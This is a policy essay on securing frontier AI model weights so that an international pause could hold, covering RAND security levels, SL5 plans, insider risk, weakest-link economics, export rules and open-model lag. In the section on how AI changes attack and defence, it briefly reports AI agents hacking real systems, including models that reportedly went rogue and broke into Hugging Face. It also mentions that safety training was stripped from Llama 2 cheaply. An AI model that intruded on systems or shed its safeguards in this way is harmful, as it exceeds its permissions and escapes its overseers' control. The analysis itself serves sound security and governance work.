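Know-how may matter as much as weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks facts about its methods are worth protecting even from people who do not have its models. Gan's figures also support the importance of know-how. Halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed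 by a quarter would lengthen it only to 13.5.

Know-how also helps with the task where weights help least, which is building a better model. A weight file contains the results of a training run, but a violator trying to improve on the model also needs the data, the training code and the record of what the developer tried and abandoned. Someone who only wants to use the model needs hardly any of this. An intruder who gets deep enough into a company's systems to copy the weights may well be able to take the training code too, so security that protects one will often protect the other.

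### Does every pause need secure weights?

A pause could work without secure weights if the existing models were still far from dangerous. If the world had paused in 2020, with GPT-3 as the frontier, the pause could have been enforceable even with a copy of GPT-3 on every university's servers, because building something dangerous would still have taken years of research and very large training runs. Inspectors would have had to assume that every country was already at the frontier and measure breakout time from there. The MIRI draft treats published models in much the same way.

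It is much harder to dispute the narrower claim that a pause needs secure weights once existing models are dangerous to run or can do much of the work of building their successors. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could then break the pause in days, and inspectors are unlikely to detect a copied file and organise a response in that time. The agreement would have to stop weights from escaping, or stop whoever had them from running them. Anthropic similarly argues in *When AI builds itself* that securing AI systems matters much more if they can fully build their own successors.

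It is uncertain whether the world has reached that stage, but it looks close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra interprets METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic has passed a further threshold in its safety policy, for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic says only that it may be about to pass it. A multi-year agreement signed in 2027 should probably assume that the best models at the start are too dangerous to let escape.

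The weakest claim is that security helps but other measures could replace it. This is true if the danger lies well beyond the frontier, because governments could make up for the two months that Gan's follower saves through theft by monitoring more cheaply, responding faster or allowing fewer chips. If matching the frontier is already dangerous, these measures cannot replace security, because Gan's agreement needs 3.45 months of warning even when monitoring costs half as much, and theft provides no warning.

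Which of these claims is right depends mostly on how far the best existing models are from being dangerous, and governments negotiating a pause would need to know that. Much of the best evidence is now in the companies' internal data, including the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

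## How well are frontier weights protected today?

The leading American developers can probably keep most criminals from stealing their weights, but probably could not stop a top-priority operation by a major state. People who have worked on the problem mostly agree on this, though their estimates are informal and the companies release little information that outsiders could use to check them.

### RAND's five security levels

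The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND, which interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for its 2024 study. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system can probably withstand. For each level, RAND also listed the minimum measures a company would need in addition to those for the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures added |
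|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, software updates, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
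| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, which runs only approved code.

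RAND identified 38 kinds of attack in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the main security system, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, reaching isolated data or networks, gaining physical access, tampering with the supply chain, and recruiting or coercing people. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with secure software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. Experts judged eight of the 38 to be beyond criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against those eight.

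The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to read the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. Its list of security measures left out anything that needed novel research, so the obstacle was mainly engineering, but RAND expected some of the work to take years and to need help from national security agencies. Ladish (2024) said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that RAND's 2023 interim study suggested the research and development might take as long as five years, which would mean until 2028.

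### Progress towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has a similar target. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the group's first draft standard. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research.

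Under the draft, a developer would build and train its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in sealed enclaves on that network, each within a single building. An enclave would run only code that the developer had tested and signed, and hardware would cap how fast data could leave, so even a thief who defeated every other defence could not get the weights out quickly. Most research would happen outside the enclaves, on the rest of the isolated network.

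A bandwidth cap low enough to prevent theft is too low for ordinary training of one model across several data centres. The sites have to exchange updates, and a full set of updates is about as large as the weights, or 5.6 terabytes for Kimi K3 at 16 bits. Thiergart and colleagues make the speculative suggestion that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives.

Current chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell generation depends on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and chipmakers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so developers have to request them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data.

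RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, but only about running finished models, not training them. It concludes that developers or governments could build an SL5 facility for this purpose today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. Because the software would be fixed and connections and physical access restricted, RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is still a plan, and RAND wants others to begin detailed design and prototyping.

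Two years earlier, RAND had called SL5 impossible for the time being, so this is progress. It may also matter more for a halt than for today's industry, because a frozen model does not need constant changes to its software. Secure training will be much harder. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study and now directs its centre on AI and security, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and need government involvement.

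The US government is still drafting guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the federal standards agency, analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which requested high-security standards. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data centre security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that important defences against states remain underfunded, including work on chips that leak information and on hardware supply chains.

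Voluntary guidance may not be enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four ways of governing AI developers. It rated only government-enforced standards as high on security, but expected them to impose the heaviest costs on the industry. It expected self-regulation to produce uneven results.

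### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic has been relatively specific about its protections. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing the weights, with limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The standard was not meant to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, or the most sophisticated insiders. It is roughly equivalent to SL3 with one measure from SL4.

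Other companies promised less at the time. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 in its early 2025 framework for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also criticised OpenAI's 2025 framework for not committing to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. These commitments date from 2025 and do not establish what security any of the companies has in place in late 2026.

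Almost nothing is public about how Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba guard their models before release. They publish the weights of many of their models, but a treaty would also have to cover the ones they keep private.

People who know the companies have estimated their security levels. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. None of these estimates comes from a published test of a company's defences, and small differences between them mean little. Still, they suggest gradual improvement over two years in which the models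 became much more capable.

The number of people with access is a good example of how far practice can lag. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview from August 2024, Nevo said that hundreds of people could reach the weights even at the most careful companies. He offered a simple calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights and the company is 98 percent sure of each. If they act independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is

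0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

With 20 people, the chance of no theft rises to 67 percent, and with 200 it falls below 2 percent. Nevo called this calculation simplistic, and 98 percent confidence in each person may be too pessimistic for well-vetted staff. But for a 90 percent chance of no theft with 50 people, the company would need to be about 99.8 percent sure of each, and few managers could honestly claim to be that sure of 50 colleagues.

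### Known thefts and breaches

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an outside attacker stealing a frontier model's complete weights. The Meta and Mistral models that appeared online in 2023 and 2024 got out after the companies had shared them. Other incidents exposed something less than the weights:

- In 2023, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
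- Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, took confidential documents about the company's AI chips. Thiergart puts the number at more than 500. A US jury convicted him in January 2026, in a case about trade secrets and not model weights.
- In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an outside contractor, according to Fortune (2026). They could use the model, but nothing suggests that they copied it. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as having found no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

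Researchers, including some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have also reconstructed one layer of OpenAI's models by querying its public service. Nevo knew of no case of anyone recovering a whole frontier model that way.

Ding and the contractor both started with legitimate access, and SL3 is supposed to handle that kind of threat. A company can have most of the SL3 measures and still lack the one that would stop a particular theft, particularly when its suppliers are less careful than it is.

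The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts said that the public never learns of the vast majority of top-level state operations. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer might not notice. Governments negotiating a pause could not safely assume that developers know where every copy of the best models is.

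### How AI changes attack and defence

RAND's levels are based on the assumption that skilled people are scarce. A criminal group usually cannot assemble the team that a large intelligence agency can, which is much of why SL3 costs less than SL5. AI is making some of the skills such a team needs easier to obtain.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts.

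The test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a good AI company has staff watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The simulated network was also not a copy of a system built to protect weights. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, but a thief with the weights could do the same. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

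AI agents have already broken into real systems, including those of Hugging Face in July (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue and hacked another tech company*, 2026). Epoch AI had already expected, based on cybersecurity tests and expert assessments, that frontier models could carry out such an attack (Barry, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

Because of these abilities, a company probably has to keep improving its defences just to stay at SL3. RAND scores the chance that a single operation succeeds, but cheap agents can make thousands of attempts. Agents are most useful for finding flaws in software and exploiting stolen credentials, and much less useful for tampering with a chip on its way to a data centre. Agents also create a new kind of insider. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their own models as possible insider threats, but the SL5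 draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI.

Encryption has also become a less certain protection. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December, reports that unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It does not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer relies on them to protect weights. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

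Switching does not protect data that someone has already copied. An attacker who holds an encrypted weight file, or has recorded one in transit, can wait for a way to decrypt it, and a long halt would keep the model valuable in the meantime.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities and launched Project Glasswing alongside it to use those abilities for defense. AI could also make it cheaper to rewrite old software in safer languages, or to produce the mathematical proofs that the most secure designs require to show that critical components work as intended. But in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo predicts that attackers will benefit first and that defenders will need time to catch up. One plausible reason, given in his earlier essay, is that an attacker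 can use a new tool at once, while a defender often has to evaluate it, get approval and install it across many systems.

### Is it realistic to protect weights from a state?

Sceptics argue that no company can keep out a top intelligence agency, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Such an agency can spend billions and needs to succeed only once. Frontier developers employ many foreign citizens who could not easily get a US security clearance. Thiergart adds that clearances take too long for the industry, that dividing staff into isolated groups would reduce productivity too much, and that leading engineers do not want to move to a data centre in the desert. Ladish guesses SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget.

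Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts much of this in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that a company could not accept a measure that halved its research speed while competitors were only months behind. But he thinks the sceptics are asking for too much, because a company does not have to protect everything. He considers weights a good priority because the files are large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly.

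Large files make weights harder to steal, but how much harder depends on how the model is used. Nevo describes an internal system that lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but returns only 100 bits per second. At that rate, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 4,000 years to extract, compared with less than five months at a million bits per second. By Nevo's conservative 2024 estimate, ChatGPT produced 100 billion bits of answers a day, which would add up to the size of Kimi K3's file in about four months. A cap loose enough for such a service could not stop a patient thief by itself, so the company would also have to check what data was leaving. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights. Brundage's argument is therefore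 stronger for unreleased models.

His point about access is right in principle, but companies have to do a lot of work to make it true. According to Nevo, hundreds of engineers and researchers did need some access under the systems companies had in 2024. A company would have to build approved interfaces for routine tasks, limit output speed for more flexible work, and set up a sealed room for the few people who need to examine the weights freely. Until then, cutting access would stop some people from doing their jobs.

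Brundage also points out that nuclear weapons and the master keys behind internet encryption are valuable, remain available for use and are rarely stolen. These examples are encouraging, but neither closely resembles a commercial AI model. Nuclear weapons mostly sit unused, and a cryptographic key, though used constantly, performs a narrow operation that experts have tested for decades. Nobody has comparable experience protecting a model that answers millions of different questions.

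He makes a stronger case when he contrasts weights with research ideas, most of which he expects would be too costly to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) supports the distinction. Weights are a single digital object, while valuable methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and someone can pass on an important one in a brief chat. A state that fails to steal a model might therefore still learn a lot about how to build one.

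On balance, Brundage's case is convincing for a small number of models that a developer runs internally or in a facility like the one RAND describes, but much less so for frontier models that hundreds of millions of people use over the internet. The sceptics' strongest point is about the burden of security, much of which comes from losing ground to competitors. A pause that bound all the leading developers would remove a large part of that burden.

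## Why does the least secure signatory matter so much?

A thief needs only one copy of a model and can take it from whichever holder guards it worst. If a treaty lets several companies and governments keep equally dangerous weights, strong defences at most of them cannot make up for poor defences at one. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A thief who publishes the weights gives the model to everyone. A state would probably keep stolen weights to itself, but others could then steal them from that state, whose defences no inspector would have seen.

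### Ten holders, one of them weak

Suppose ten holders have equally dangerous weights. Nine of them each have a 1 percent chance of losing their weights to a thief in any given year, and the tenth has a 20 percent chance. If the thefts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.80 ≈ 27 percent.

Over five years, it rises to about 79 percent. The table compares some ways to reduce it.

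| Change | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 79% |
| Halve the risk at all nine strong holders | 24% | 74% |
| Halve the risk at the weak holder | 18% | 62% |
| Bring the weak holder up to the others' standard | 10% | 39% |
| Remove the weak holder's copy | 9% | 36% |

Halving the risk at the nine well-protected organisations therefore achieves much less than halving it at the weak one. But even without the weak one, the nine together would have a more than one-in-three chance of a theft within five years. Adding more holders also raises the risk. Thirty-one holders with a 1 percent annual risk each would be about as likely to suffer a theft as the original ten, including the weak one.

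Real thefts would not be independent, because the holders buy the same chips, run much of the same software and face the same attackers. This makes little difference to the chance of at least one theft in a single year, which is between 20 percent (the weak holder's own risk) and 29 percent (the sum of all ten risks) however the risks are connected. A flaw that all ten holders share would move the chance towards 20 percent, but would also make it more likely that several models are stolen together.

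The five-year figure is less reliable, because a holder that is badly protected this year will probably be badly protected next year. Suppose the tenth holder's yearly risk is equally likely to be 40 percent or zero. The first-year figure is still 27 percent, but the five-year figure drops from 79 to 66 percent.

If the weak holder gives up its copy, attackers who would have robbed it may turn to the other nine. If this doubled the risk at each of them, their combined yearly risk would be 17 percent instead of 9.

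### Who has reason to invest too little?

Security against theft is partly a public good, meaning that other people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that the amount of a public good can depend on the sum of people's contributions, on the largest contribution, or on the smallest, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain.

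Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this idea to computer systems. Each party gains a value v if the system holds and pays a cost c for each unit of effort. In the weakest-link case, a party's payoff is

v × P(lowest effort by anyone) − c × own effort,

where P is the chance that the system holds. Effort above the lowest level is wasted, so nobody has a reason to exceed it. Security can be no better than the level preferred by the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

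Suppose P is 1 − e^(−effort). A party acting alone would then stop investing when the chance of failure had fallen to c/v. A strong party whose benefit is 100 times its unit cost would accept a 1 percent risk, and a weak party with a ratio of 5 would accept 20 percent. Together they end up at 20 percent. If their unit costs are equal, the best risk level for the two combined is about 2 percent.

The theory therefore predicts that the party that loses least from a theft, or finds protection most expensive, will invest too little in security. A developer whose whole business depends on one model would lose a lot. A government with a licensed copy of someone else's model, or a contractor for whom the model is a small part of its work, would lose much less.

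Underinvestment is less of a problem for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods. In Varian's model, identical parties do not underinvest, because each knows that its own neglect would weaken the whole system. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that the weakest-link rule moderates underinvestment, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong experimental support for the theory. But Varian also shows that if the parties' costs differ, the system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs.

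Varian counts only the parties' own losses, but an escaped AI model could also harm countries that hold no weights, so even ten identical holders might do too little. A range of outcomes is also possible, including one in which everyone does very little because everyone else does. Varian finds that the best of these outcomes prevails if one party moves first and the others can see what it has done, but security is hard to see from outside. Barbieri and Malueg find in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best outcome is inefficient when parties know only their own costs.

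The ten holders are also not a pure weakest-link case, because better security at the nine strong ones still reduces the total risk a little. The weak holder makes those improvements a fifth less valuable. A strong developer therefore still has good reason to protect its own weights, but it would usually reduce the risk more per dollar by improving the weakest holder's security.

### Where the weights are

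Every data centre that serves a model has to load its weights, so a popular model's weights exist in many copies. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as directly, and OpenAI sells access to its models through Microsoft's. Encryption may prevent a cloud company's staff from reading the weights, but security still depends partly on the company's buildings and employees.

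Some copies of model weights are on government systems. In 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for US agencies that handle classified material, and OpenAI agreed to provide a model for a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Classified networks are harder to reach from outside, but the developer does not control the security of the copies stored on them.

Other copies of model weights are abroad. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and any model running there would need its weights on site. IFP, an American think tank, notes in a 2026 report that US and Chinese developers both use a lot of computing power in third countries. It adds that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If so, the weights of the leading Chinese model were in a Thai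 data centre before Moonshot published them.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to the number of places a thief could try. If a country has ten sites, the least secure one may be a foreign building run by another company.

### The American rule on weights stored abroad

The United States has written a rule for this problem but has not enforced it. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced export controls on advanced chips and on the unpublished weights of certain AI models (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the rule required a license for exports to any destination, with exceptions for low-risk places and for approved users who met security conditions.

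The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export such weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. But they could store the most advanced American models abroad only under stringent security conditions. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so its reach would have shrunk as open models improved.

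On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It also planned to repeal the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury warned that this left exporters of covered weights to judge their own legal risk, since the government has five years to bring a case.

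New export controls that took effect in November 2026 concern computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists licence requirements for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries, including Thailand and Malaysia. The BIS announcement (2026) mentions chips and servers but not model weights.

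The 2025 rule is still a useful model for a treaty because it attached a security condition to a copy of the weights before the copy left the country. Even with full enforcement, it would have been only a partial solution, because an American export rule does not bind Chinese developers or set a standard for weights that stay in the United States.

### Signatories that leak or leave

A signatory's security might be weak because it is careless or short of money, but it might also be weak on purpose. A government that wants an ally to have a model, or wants the pause to collapse without being blamed, could leave a server poorly guarded and let someone steal the weights. It could then report the theft and express regret. Other governments might suspect the truth, but a staged theft can leave the same traces as a real one.

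*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, leaves open whether a departing state must give up its model weights. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the others certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI, including systems above the treaty's thresholds. It must also make its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) permanently inoperable or move them out of its territory to approved control. The draft's example of such an asset is equipment for making advanced chips, and it does not name weights.

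The ban on deploying dangerous systems could cover an old frontier model, and negotiators could add weights to the list of assets. But a state could copy the weights on the first day of its notice year, or years earlier, then hand over its chips and wait until it can get more.

Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest ways to make leaving harder, such as mutual kill switches in chip clusters, chips that need several countries' approval to keep working, or moving important infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate it. All of these act on hardware. Under the MIRI draft, a state that has left could still face sabotage or even military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. This threat may deter it from using the weights in a large data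 centre, but probably not from keeping them.

### How could an agreement protect its weakest point?

Removing copies is the most reliable remedy, because it does not depend on the weak holder improving its security. In the example above, it reduces the yearly risk from 27 to 9 percent. The weak holder could still use the model over a network by sending requests to a better-protected site and receiving only the answers. This would usually be enough for a hospital system or a tax office. A defence ministry would be reluctant to send secret questions to another country's servers, or to depend on a service that the other country could switch off. If it insists on its own copy, it could receive a less capable model whose theft would matter less.

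This works for customers, but not for a state that has trained its own frontier model and will not give it up. An agreement needs a minimum security standard for such states and some way to audit whether they meet it. The standard would have to reflect the attackers each state faces. A requirement to keep out criminals would do little to protect a pause if a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights. The audits would also need to continue, because a site that passes one could later hire a careless contractor.

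Powerful signatories may be able to avoid audits. The MIRI draft lets the parties check a suspicious site through a challenge inspection, but only if its executive council agrees by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. If security audits worked the same way, the two most important holders of model weights could refuse them.

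A signatory that cannot afford the standard may need help. In the two-party illustration of Varian's model, cutting the risk from 20 percent to 2 percent costs the weak party more than it gains, but the strong party's net gain is about eleven times the weak party's net loss. The strong party could pay for the whole improvement and still be far better off. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a secure data centre for running finished models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept, or $277–345 million at enterprise scale. A wealthy state could afford to build a few for others.

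The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Scher and colleagues mention in a footnote, is a precedent. Starting in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet states. In 1994, a related centre was set up to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. The precedent fits smaller signatories better than it fits China, because the Soviet Union's successors badly needed money after its collapse and China in 2026 does not.

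Liability is less promising, at least in its simplest form. If every holder had to compensate the others in full after a theft, each would expect its own losses to be covered and would have no reason to spend anything on security. In a weakest-link system, one holder's neglect would then undo everyone else's work. Varian shows that a negligence rule does better. The parties agree on a level of care, and after a failure only those who fell short of it pay.

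A negligence rule would also help with deliberate leaks, because it would be enough to show that the server lacked the agreed protections, without proving intent. But the other signatories would have to know whose copy leaked, which may be impossible to tell if several holders have the same file. A developer could make each copy slightly different, though a thief might remove the differences by training the model a little further. A government can also refuse to pay, and payment wouldn't undo the leak. I would therefore use liability to support an audited standard, not to replace it.

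### Why would rivals help each other defend?

The United States and China would each like to steal the other's best models, but neither wants a terrorist group to have them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, and lists protecting weights as one way to do this. So each rival has a reason to want the other's defences to be good enough to stop criminals and small hostile states.

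Signatories' interests diverge when the goal is to keep out major powers. IFP's report, for example, recommends that American agencies develop common guidelines for protecting weights from foreign states, partly so that China cannot quickly erase the American lead. It also recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines on the risks of automated AI research. A government could sensibly do both, but it would be unlikely to share its best defensive methods with the country it is defending against.

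Spying also helps to enforce agreements. The MIRI draft relies heavily on the parties' own intelligence services to find hidden data centres and forbidden research. If the United States helped China build a network that no foreign agency could enter, it might lose its best way of learning that China was cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues describe another reason to leave rivals exposed. They argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, which is harder to carry out against a well-defended project.

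Some defences avoid much of this conflict. For example, a cap on how fast data can leave a building does not hide the building from satellites or protect its power supply. Rivals could agree on measures like these without giving up all their means of watching or threatening each other. They would still lose the chance to steal each other's weights, so each would have to care more about protecting its own weights than about stealing the other's. A country that is well ahead would accept that trade more readily than one that is behind.

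Help is also easier to give when engineers don't have to visit a rival's most secret site. Governments can publish designs, warn each other about flaws in widely used software, or pay for security in a smaller country. Data centres in third countries would be a good place to start, because American and Chinese developers both use them and each side has reason to worry that the other could get in.

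## Does securing weights matter if open models and distillation are close behind?

A closed frontier model stolen today may be matched within a few months by one that anyone can download for free. Developers of open-weight models stay close behind the leaders, and some seem to do so partly by training on the leaders' model outputs, which they can buy. If so, the tens of billions of dollars that SL5 data centres might cost would buy only a short delay. This is probably the best argument against making weight security a condition for a pause. It is strong while everyone is still racing, but much weaker under an agreement that stops the followers as well as the leaders.

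### How far behind are open models?

The most recent estimate is that open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as a given open model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so it was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

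Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up even if it comes out ahead in only 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on how long a task each model can complete.

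*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, rates the Chinese company's open model about level with GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, six months after GPT-5.2. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the US frontier, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so a model gains more from solving hard tasks.

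Hacking ability matters particularly for a pause. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the October figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it. The lag is four to six months on public benchmarks. The longest estimate, eight to ten months, comes from private benchmarks, whose questions are not published.

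These lags do not follow a steady trend. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) half-jokingly extended a trend line that put the lag at zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for that date. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. New American restrictions could widen it further, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

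### Why benchmark lag can misstate the real gap

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, since developers can train on the questions or on very similar ones. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark (75 percent to 81), but by 36 points on PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private (42 percent to 78). The two benchmarks involve different work, so training on the public one may not explain the whole difference.

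An average score can also hide failure at the hardest step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in Chrome's software and asked it to build attacks. The model scored 32 percent for partial progress but never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On a simulated company network, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. An attacker can try again, and if attempts are independent, 22 of them at that rate give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A real target would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

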